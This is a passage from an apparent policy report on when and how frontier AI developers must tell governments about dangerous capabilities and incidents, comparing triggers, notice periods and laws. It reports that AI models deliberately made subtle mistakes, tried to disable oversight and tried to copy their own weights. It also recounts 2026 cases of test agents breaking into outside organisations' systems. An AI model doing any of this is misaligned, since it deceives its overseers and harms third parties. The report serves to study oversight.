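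The standard is vague, though, and combining it with heavy penalties encourages companies to report everything, since they could be fined for leaving something out but rarely for including too much. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would need some time to review even a few documents as long as Anthropic's risk factors. The justices in *TSC* worried about this kind of avalanche of information. A strict length limit on the first report would help, and so would a rule that a company can't rely on a warning it buried in an appendix.

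A bigger problem is that the developer would decide for itself what counts as material. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* describes a similar dispute over Anthropic's safety policy, which tied one of the company's duties to a "public release" without defining the phrase. According to the post, Anthropic counted its public announcement as the release, although launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. The critic's reading may be wrong, but Anthropic got to choose the reading that gave it more time. It would have at least as much freedom in interpreting a word like "material".

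Securities law has the same problem and partly solves it by relying on outsiders. Auditors check the accounts, the SEC investigates, and when a hidden fact comes out, shareholders can see from the fall in the share price that they may have a case. None of this happens automatically when a company keeps a test result from a government agency. An AI law would need substitutes, such as protected whistleblowers and assessors who can look at internal models.

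A reporting rule for AI developers could also borrow the EU's practice of making companies justify a delay. Whenever a developer saw signs of a dangerous ability and decided not to report it, the person responsible would write down the reasons and the date. Officials or assessors could later read these records and penalise decisions that were unreasonable at the time. In doubtful cases, the developer could send the agency two paragraphs and let an official decide whether the matter was important.

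## Which events should start the duty to disclose?

If only one event could start the duty to disclose, it should probably be the start of internal use, with testing required by then. The other options either reveal little about the model or depend on the developer discovering something it might prefer not to know. But staff can use a model for weeks before anyone notices its most dangerous ability, so a good rule needs more than one trigger.

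*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what developers should report and to whom, but does not settle what should trigger a report. The options it discusses are a date, such as a certain number of days before release, and a level of capability or risk, which may be harder to define. The table compares six events that could start the duty.

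| Trigger | When the duty starts | What it covers well | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Large new models | Small models with dangerous abilities | Train smaller models, or count the computing favourably |
| Early sign of a dangerous ability | During training or early tests | Abilities that are still developing | Sudden jumps between tests | Test rarely, or call the sign inconclusive |
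| Capability threshold | After testing | Known dangers with good tests | Dangers that nobody has a test for | Skip tests, or run weak ones |
| Internal use | When staff start using the model | Models that the company never releases | Theft or accidents before then | Describe the use as testing |
| Dangerous finding | When the model produces it | Flaws that someone can fix | Abilities that nobody has tried out | Leave the model's output unexamined |
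| Incident | After something goes wrong | Problems that tests did not reveal | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Monitor poorly, or define incidents narrowly |

### Compute and company size

A compute trigger gives the earliest notice, but Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two ways it could miss a dangerous system. A company could run dozens of small models as a team, each below the threshold. Or it could use a large model to invent a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor with much less compute. A law could cover the successor on the grounds that a covered model helped design it, but someone would then have to work out how much of the design came from the model rather than from human researchers.

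Their alternative would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The company would report at regular intervals whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and which tests it had run to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether a retrained model counts as a new one.

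A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but this seems a minor worry because banking and labour law already have ways to deal with it, and few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. A small company with a dangerous model is a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough once dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. Regular reports can also be slow, because a company that discovered something alarming the day after filing one could wait for the next, unless the discovery led to a major decision.

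### Early signs of a dangerous ability

Developers often suspect a dangerous ability before they can confirm it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that the duty to disclose start when developers see signs of such an ability, or even earlier.

One proposal is to break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that the ability requires. A thief must be able to hold a tool before learning to pick a lock, and to pick a lock before breaking into a vault. Developers would agree on these skills and group them into zones by how close they are to a red line. A developer would tell a government body such as AISI whenever tests first showed that a model had one of the skills.

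Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about how people might affect it. In later zones, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Near the red line, it can hide its goals even under strong oversight.

The early zones are too broad to be useful triggers, since "can achieve goals" describes every AI agent on sale. Models also reached some of the later zones quickly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a primer on governing internal use, cites experiments in which models deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to outside servers. A government that had adopted Pistillo and Stix's proposal when they made it in December 2024 would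 probably have received many of the early warnings about scheming within months, possibly before it had decided what to do with them.

The approach seems more promising for hacking, which has steps that developers can test separately. A model might first find known flaws in software, then unknown ones, then write code to exploit them, and finally combine several exploits to take over a network. A notice at the second step would give defenders some time to prepare for the fourth. They would have less time if the model passed several steps between rounds of testing.

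### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Legislators could save themselves some work by borrowing the thresholds that developers already use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four. A model passes one if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons
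- replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new types
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems
- replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress.

None of these is about hacking, the only ability that Executive Order 14409 covers. The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarifies that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. If a law had relied on Anthropic's threshold, these revisions would have changed what the law required twice.

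It is also getting harder to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed its threshold for AI research at the time. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Developers promise less about telling governments than about testing. Pistillo and Stix quote a 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which said the company would "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard, and they note that the timing was unclear. Version 3.4 of the policy has no equivalent promise. Its closest commitment is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model the company has already analysed in public. This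 applies only to risks from misalignment or automated research, and governments would get the analysis at the same time as everyone else. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will share the most worrying routes to an attack with policymakers, but it does not set a deadline or promise to identify the model. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, and it has told governments about dangerous capabilities without promising to.

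Google DeepMind's wording is more direct but leaves the company a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause about models that reach a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. If such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aim[s] to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities. The evaluation gave its information-sharing policy half marks because of phrases like "may" and "aim to".

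The word "unmitigated" may weaken the promise further. If Google DeepMind had a model that could help someone make a weapon, but believed its filters would prevent this, it could reasonably decide that the clause did not apply. A government would still want to know about the model, because anyone who stole the weights could run it without the filters.

Pistillo and Stix found that OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework had no mechanism for notifying a government. In June 2026, the company committed to let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release, but this would not help with a model that passed a threshold and stayed inside the company.

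So a government that wants to hear about a threshold when a model passes it will probably have to require this by law.

### How many of the notices would be useful?

Every test sometimes misses a dangerous model or raises a false alarm, and a developer may run its tests on many versions of a model. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a developer tests 210 versions of its models in a year, including snapshots from training and variants with different tools. Ten of them can carry out a certain kind of attack, and the other 200 can't. An automated test misses 20% of the dangerous versions and raises a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. If the developer sends a notice after every alarm, the government will receive an average of 28 notices, 20 of them wrong.

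Now suppose human experts check each alarm with a slower test, which misses one in eight of the dangerous versions they check and wrongly flags one in 20 of the harmless ones. The table also includes a more cautious rule, under which the experts test all 210 versions and the developer sends a notice if either test raises an alarm.

| When the developer sends a notice | Useful notices | Useless notices | Dangerous versions missed |
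|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm from the automated test | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Only after the experts confirm the alarm | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| After an alarm from either test | Almost 10 | 29 | Fewer than 1 |

The confirming test removes nearly all the useless notices, but it misses one more version and adds a delay while the experts work. The cautious rule catches nearly everything, but the experts have to test 210 versions instead of 28.

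I think the best compromise is a short notice after the first alarm, followed by a correction or a fuller report once the experts have finished. In this example, the government would get a first notice about every 13 days. Five such developers would together send fewer than three a week, which a small office could easily read if each notice were a page long. Most of the notices would be wrong, though, and getting used to that might make the office slow to react to the correct ones.

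These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose a harmless version triggered an alarm because its training data included the test's answers. Experts who used the same questions would probably confirm the mistake. The confirming test should therefore use different questions and, ideally, different people.

The results also depend heavily on how common the ability is. If only one of the 210 versions were dangerous, the automated test would raise about 21 false alarms and at most one useful alarm. If 150 were dangerous, it would raise 120 correct alarms and only six false ones, but most of the correct ones would give the government no new information. A threshold is therefore most informative for a fairly short time, while the ability is new. A sensible rule would require developers to give notice when a version first reaches a given level, and after that only when a version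 does markedly better.

A vaguely defined duty to disclose can produce too many useless reports, as with materiality, or too few reports if companies fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, found wide agreement that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

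### The start of internal use

Internal use is easier to prove than knowledge of a dangerous ability. When a company gives staff access to a model, it creates accounts, permissions and computing bills that an auditor can later use to check when access began. Kwon and Casper give another reason to pay attention to internal use. Companies often improve a released product after it causes visible problems, but outsiders can't put the same pressure on a company over a model they have never seen.

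*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that developers test a model before staff use it, particularly for scheming and the ability to evade control. Developers would share the results and a system card with selected outsiders, possibly including government agencies. An independent board would decide whether staff could use the model. The paper suggests that government officials could eventually make up this board when a model raised national security concerns. The government would then learn of every such model before staff used it, but it could also stop a company from using its own model. That power goes far beyond disclosure, and most developers would presumably resist it.

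Legislators would have to define when internal use begins. Typing one question into a half-trained snapshot is use in some sense, but a notice about every snapshot would be pointless. US chemical regulation offers a possible model. According to the primer, a company that wants to test-market a new chemical must show the Environmental Protection Agency that it won't pose an unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and number of people who will receive the chemical or be exposed to it.

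A rule for AI could similarly let a developer test a model with up to 50 named employees for two weeks. The developer would have to notify the government before exceeding those limits or letting the model work unsupervised. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to give notice by 24 February if it had given the first early version of Mythos Preview to more than 50 people that day.

Legislators could also borrow existing wording. The primer lists several US bills that count a company's internal use of an AI system as "deploying" it. One of them, from Vermont, would have required a risk assessment before deployment and test results one, six and twelve months afterwards. Follow-up reports like these are a good idea for frontier models, because staff often discover abilities that the first tests missed.

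A developer could most easily avoid this trigger by describing real work as testing. Limits on the number of users and the length of a test would help, since 2,000 engineers writing production code for three months are plainly not running a test. A developer could also avoid the trigger by continually improving a model that staff already use rather than introducing a "new" one. The regular reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would deal with this fairly well.

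### Findings and incidents

Some dangers become clear only from what a model produces. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report when a model discovers new vulnerabilities in software, hardware or cryptographic products. Their 2024 list would have covered the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

A duty to report every finding would produce far too many notices. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find thousands, most of them minor, and the AI developer should usually report them to the people who maintain the software. The government needs to hear about the first finding of a new kind, or one too serious for the maintainers to deal with alone.

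*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts the process security researchers use to report software flaws to cover a model's abilities. A "finder" reports to a government coordinator, which passes serious cases to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for the threatened systems. In its example, a developer tests a model partway through training and learns that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, which verifies the result. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

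This is an invented story in which everyone does their job. The proposal acknowledges that the happy ending also depends on attackers not knowing that the ability exists or not having a model that has it. An agency that receives a notice should therefore ask early how many other developers are likely to reach the same ability soon.

Incidents are the easiest trigger to justify politically, because by then something has gone wrong. They can also reveal problems that developers did not test for. But a duty that starts with harm comes too late to prevent it. Kolt and colleagues would improve on this by including "near misses", such as a model's failed attempt to break out of its test environment. A report of the attempt could help other developers strengthen their own environments before a model escapes.

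A company that monitors its models badly will discover few incidents and even fewer near misses, so if officials judged companies by how many reports they filed, those with the worst monitoring would look safest.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Duties that depend on what a developer knows can give it a reason not to investigate. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating those properties. Kolt and colleagues also think a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

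If only a test result can start the duty to disclose, developers have a financial reason not to test. Suppose a new test has a one in ten chance of raising an alarm, and an alarm would delay a launch at a cost of $100 million. Running the test then costs the developer $10 million on average, and skipping it costs nothing. If the law instead treats an untested model as if it had raised an alarm, skipping the test costs $100 million for certain, so the developer will want to run it.

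Anthropic used to apply a version of the second approach to itself. Under its May 2025 policy, it was to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under version 3.4, a model counts as passing the automated research threshold only if the company determines that it has, and the 30-day period for publishing an analysis starts from that determination. The older approach was better for disclosure because the company had to act when it was in doubt. But as tests become harder to interpret, a developer using that approach might be unable to clear any of its models and would have to report them all.

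Companies are probably more tempted to avoid testing for some capabilities than for others. They want to know how well a model writes and analyses code, because customers pay for that, and the same tests show a good deal about its ability to hack. Few customers pay for skill at deception or at making pathogens, so legislators should worry most about whether companies test for those.

The most direct solution is to require particular tests before internal use and again before release, but a developer could comply while testing badly. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought there was little risk that this had seriously distorted the results. The omission was apparently a mistake, but a company that wanted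 a low score could leave out the same techniques deliberately. Required tests therefore need minimum standards of effort, and someone outside the company has to check that those standards are met.

A law can also start the duty when a competent developer *should* have known about a danger. An investigator could ask what other frontier developers test for, what the company's staff had noticed, and whether a manager had cancelled a test that looked likely to go badly. This standard would discourage deliberate ignorance without the law having to list every test a company must run. But it would be weak against new kinds of danger, because a company could truthfully say that nobody else was testing for them. It would also tend to work slowly, since most investigations begin after someone has been harmed.

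Outsiders can look for dangers even if the company doesn't. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would let contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators report directly to the coordinator. It also notes that contracted testers and companies had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a result was. The simplest solution is to let either of them send the notice and have the coordinator decide how serious the result is.

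Developers also have reasons to fear honest reporting. The same proposal lists leaks of trade secrets, damage to a company's reputation, and the risk that testing itself is illegal. If a model could work out classified nuclear information, the people testing it might break secrecy laws just by asking it to. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbours" that would protect companies from liability arising from what they report, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Safe harbours would help with lawsuits, but they wouldn't protect a developer from an export ban like the one in June. Preventing such a ban would require Congress to limit how officials can respond to a report.

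### A threshold that developers can't see

The NSA's classified threshold for hacking avoids some of these problems. Because it is secret, developers can't train their models to fail the tests or deliberately stop just below the threshold. Secrecy also keeps foreign governments from learning exactly which abilities worry American officials most.

But a developer can't comply with a threshold it doesn't know. This matters less under the voluntary framework, because a company can ask whether its model is covered. If Congress made notification compulsory, the company would have to guess when its duty began, and a court would probably be reluctant to let the government fine it for guessing wrong. Sharing the threshold with a few employees who have security clearances would help only a little, because many of the researchers who understand the model best are foreign nationals who could not easily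 get a clearance.

Asking the NSA also gives away part of the secret. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, and its results closely track the NSA's. It submits a snapshot that scores 50 and learns that the snapshot is not covered, so the threshold must be higher. It then submits one that scores 75, and keeps halving the range. After seven answers, it knows the threshold to within one point. Few developers would have snapshots at the right scores, and the two tests would never match perfectly, but a company that trains many versions could get a fairly good estimate. The NSA could make this harder by limiting the number of submissions or by changing its benchmark regularly.

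A compulsory system could use a simple public screen, like the one Tech Policy Press suggested for the voluntary framework, to decide which models developers must submit for the classified tests. If the threshold were low, a developer would gain little by gaming the screen unless it could push a dangerous model's score below the threshold. The NSA would then have to test many harmless models, as in the example with the 210 versions, and would need enough staff to do so quickly.

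## How much notice is enough?

A month is probably long enough for a government to test a new model, but too short for software makers and their customers to fix the flaws the model can exploit. A developer can usually send a short notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident, but discovering it may take a long time. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice the earliest of its cases.

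A law on unreleased models needs to set the waiting period for access before release separately from the deadline for reports after an event, because a longer waiting period gives officials more time, while a longer reporting deadline gives the developer more time.

### Fourteen, 30, 45 or 90 days before release

Executive Order 14409 sets a voluntary window of 30 days. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft had 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. BGR describes the 90-day window as voluntary too, which casts doubt on the claim that the draft contained a compulsory review. Senator Warner's bill would require 45 days. The table gives rough estimates of what each window allows.

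| Time before release | What would probably fit | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Running existing tests once and briefing the agencies most affected | Designing tests for a new kind of ability |
| 30 days | Repeating the tests, trying harder to draw out the model's abilities and checking surprising results | Most software patches |
| 45 days | Testing a second snapshot if the developer changes the model | Many software patches |
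| 90 days | Designing new tests, and writing most patches | Getting everyone to install the patches |

Outside testers have often had less than a month. METR got access to OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its release in April 2025. METR tested the model only with simple agent software, and expected that more work would have led to better performance. The Financial Times reported the same month that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

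That is a good argument for a 90-day window, but it is weaker than it used to be. GPT-4's testers had to work out how to test such a model at all, whereas testers now start with ready-made benchmarks and simulated networks.

Giving outside testers extra weeks does little to reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had got into real systems, or about one in 23,500. If an outside tester could manage 30 long runs a day and the behaviour were equally rare in its tests, the tester would have about a 4% chance of seeing a case in 30 days and an 11% chance in 90. Searching the developer's own logs would work much better, since Anthropic had identified all its incidents by the day after it started looking.

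Negotiations can also use up the notice period. On 11 May 2026, Sharecast News (2026) reported that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about access to Mythos and that the talks were still at an early stage. This was 34 days after the date on the Mythos system card, so a 30-day window would already have closed. Governments and developers should agree on confidentiality and security before there is a model to test.

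Patching is slower than testing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, found that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already using. On these figures, a hospital could easily still be exposed 100 days after a model found a flaw in its software.

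Both figures predate the current models, which can help write patches as well as attacks. People also work faster in an emergency. On 21 July, OpenAI said a supplier was still working on a fix for a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the supplier had fixed it by 29 July. A 30-day window may be enough for the few worst flaws, but a model like Mythos Preview could find far more than a few.

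### What a month costs the developer

If a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and expects a new model to raise this by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $410 million in sales, and a 90-day delay about $1.2 billion. It could lose more if customers left for a rival's newer model. Anthropic released two models about three weeks apart in September 2026. At that pace, a model delayed by 90 days might be out of date at launch, and an agency could be testing several models from each company at once.

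A notice period causes no delay if it fits inside the time a developer spends on its own tests. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves for six weeks, which would have covered a 30-day notice period and all but three days of a 45-day one. A 90-day period would have delayed the company by 48 days. For a developer with a similar schedule, going from 45 days to 90 would add far more delay than going from 14 to 45.

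A compulsory wait would also do less competitive harm than a voluntary one. If every developer had to wait a month, they would still launch in the same order. Under the voluntary US framework, a developer that doesn't take part can launch ahead of those that do.

Developers do accept long interruptions that they choose themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month in April. After the July incidents, the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It could continue other work during both pauses, so they were less disruptive than a month without a new product would have been, but they still suggest that a frontier developer can tolerate a month's delay.

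### The clocks for mergers and software flaws

US merger law has used a fixed waiting period since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If the agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If they are worried, they can make a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait, usually until 30 days after the companies supply them. The agencies make second requests in only a few per cent of cases, and they have to go to court to block a merger.

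The system assumes that a merger will stay much the same while officials study it, and that most of the harm would come after it closes. The companies must also operate separately during the wait. AI development doesn't fit this system very well. A developer may retrain its model during the review, and AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks. Staff can also use the model throughout the review, which is a bit like letting two merging companies set prices together while the agencies decide.

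An AI version would therefore require the developer to identify the snapshot it had submitted and report any large change. It might also need to limit internal use until the period ended. The second request would be easier to adapt to AI. Most models could pass through a short first period, and officials could hold the few alarming ones for longer under published rules.

The best-known deadline for software flaws instead determines when the finder can publish. Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker finishes in time, Project Zero usually waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

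A 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw assumes that someone can fix it, that attackers probably won't find it first, and that the prospect of publication will make the maker hurry. The first assumption often holds for flaws found by AI models. The second is less safe than it was. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, any paying customer might be able to find a flaw in March that only an internal model could find in January, before the 90 days were over.

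The 90-day norm doesn't suit a dangerous ability, because no software maker can patch a model's skill at breaking into browsers, and announcing that skill on day 90 would not make anyone safer. The seven-day exception is more useful for AI policy because it shortens the deadline when people are already in danger.

### How long the 2026 breaches went unnoticed

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in late May an internal team saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

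The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own report, which gives these dates.

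The table compares this case with three others from the same months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester knew | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reportedly told the FBI; date not public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May–June | Weeks before 4 September | OpenAI reported to the European Commission by 7 September; exact date not public | 4 September by Reuters, 5 September by OpenAI |
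| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | 24 July | None mentioned by Anthropic | 30 July |
| Agents tested by AISI target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

In the Hugging Face case, the first notice apparently came from the victim. Citing press reports, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August that Hugging Face had told the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was later briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Ted Lieu's office.

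OpenAI's delay in disclosing the German wiki incident was partly a choice. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. Casar called its reply of 31 August insufficient because it omitted the logs they had requested.

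When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident, it said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company but would not give the date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", since EU law requires a report without undue delay. Later in September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had also hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face as early as May.

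Anthropic was much quicker once it started looking. It began its search on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. But Anthropic only began the search because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. This is good evidence for prompt disclosure, since one company's report led another to discover its own problem within three days. If OpenAI had told an agency about the June alert, and the agency had warned other developers, Anthropic might have started looking several weeks sooner.

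### Twenty-four hours, 72 hours or 15 days

California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours when people are in imminent danger, while New York's law and the FRONTIER Act give them 72 hours.

In 24 hours, a developer can stop the model, save the logs and warn anyone in danger. AISI ended its test within about an hour of the first alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day. A government institute has less reason than a company to hesitate before calling another agency, but a company could do the practical work just as fast.

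A developer can often identify both the model and the victims within 72 hours. OpenAI made a public statement two days after its alert on 19 July. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the victims after identifying its incidents.

Fifteen days is long enough for a developer to correct its first statement. A week after its own first statement, OpenAI (2026) clarified that the unnamed model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. But 15 days is too short for a full explanation. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after it identified its agents.

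It is sensible to ask for two reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest a simple notice first when a detailed one would get in the way of the response, and a fuller report later. The EU's Code of Practice already uses staged reporting. Arnold and Llerena also think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more relaxed deadlines. That seems right for the full report but risky for the first notice. According to Sabin, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own internal systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The danger was continuing, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known.

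None of these deadlines would have brought an earlier warning in July, because OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after discovering it. An earlier trigger would have made more difference. If the duty had started with the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour notice would have been due on 30 June, eight days before the main attack. A 15-day notice would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was near its peak. Officials might have done nothing with the 72-hour notice, since OpenAI's own staff had judged that the test could continue, but they would have had a week to ask for a second opinion.

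### One model under every regime

Suppose a large US-listed developer trains a model in 2027. The developer sells its products in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Training passes the EU's compute threshold on 10 February and 10^26 operations in April. On 1 May, the developer finds through testing that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Staff start using it on 10 May. On 20 June, the model breaks into another company's systems, without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer, and the developer notices the same day. Trusted partners, including one in the EU, get the model on 1 August, and the public gets it on 1 September.

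The table treats the bills and the proposed rule as if they were in force. It also assumes the developer sends its summaries of internal use at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Regime | First learns of the ability | First learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports proposed under Biden | Between late May and late August | Never, unless officials ask |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | 2 July if the developer offers the full 30 days; otherwise later or never | Never |
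| White House Accord (voluntary) | Never | Never |
| California's SB 53 | 30 June if the summary mentions it; otherwise 1 August | Never |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 30 June if the summary mentions it; otherwise 1 August, or earlier through an outside assessor | 23 June |
| Warner's testing requirement (bill) | 17 June if giving partners the model counts as release; otherwise 18 July | Only if testers come across it |
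| AISI's agreements (voluntary) | Whenever the developer gives access, or never | Never, unless the developer chooses to report it |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 1 August | 25 June, if the Act covers the model before it goes on sale |
| SEC's rule on cyber incidents | Never | Never, unless the developer's own systems or data are affected |

Some of these dates depend on interpretation. Under Biden's proposed rule, the developer could treat the model as unfinished and leave the test result out of its late-May answers, and the next answers would not be due until late August. Under the executive order, the date depends on the length of the window. A 14-day window would open on 18 July, whereas the 90-day window in the May draft would have given the government access on 3 May, a week before staff started using the model.

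California's "never" is based on the state's own reading of its law. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from its emergency services office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't help, because California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident the same way, as Arnold and Llerena point out. If the June break-in did qualify, New York would get a report by 23 June and California by 5 July.

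It is uncertain when the EU would learn of the incident, because it is unclear how the Commission will treat serious incidents that happen before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, asks the Commission to clarify this. The Commission would at least know by 24 February that a large model was coming, more than two months before the developer measured the dangerous ability.

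Of the binding rules in force, only the EU's might require a report of the June break-in. None would be certain to reveal the ability before 1 August, 92 days after the developer measured it and 83 days after staff began using the model.

The calendar also optimistically assumes that the developer notices the break-in at once. If the developer took 12 days, as OpenAI did after the start of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its agents were responsible, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would move to 5 July and the EU's to 7 July. If it took 12 weeks, and Anthropic took at least that long with its earliest case, it would find out on 12 September, 11 days after releasing the model to the public.

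Requiring developers to search the logs of high-risk tests before anyone outside the company gets the model would probably fix this, but a shorter reporting deadline would not. If the developer searched as quickly as Anthropic did, it could start on 28 July and still learn about the break-in before its partners got the model on 1 August.

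## How can a developer warn a government without spreading the dangerous details?

Even a timely report can cause harm if it teaches an attacker something. The usual solution is to tell most people only that a danger exists, how serious it is and what to do about it, and to give the technical details to the few who need them to fix the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in December 2026, after their unreleased models found weaknesses in internet cryptography. The methods seem to have stayed secret, but the public warnings were confusing for several days, and outsiders still can't tell how quickly the companies informed the government.

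### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks about the subject had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

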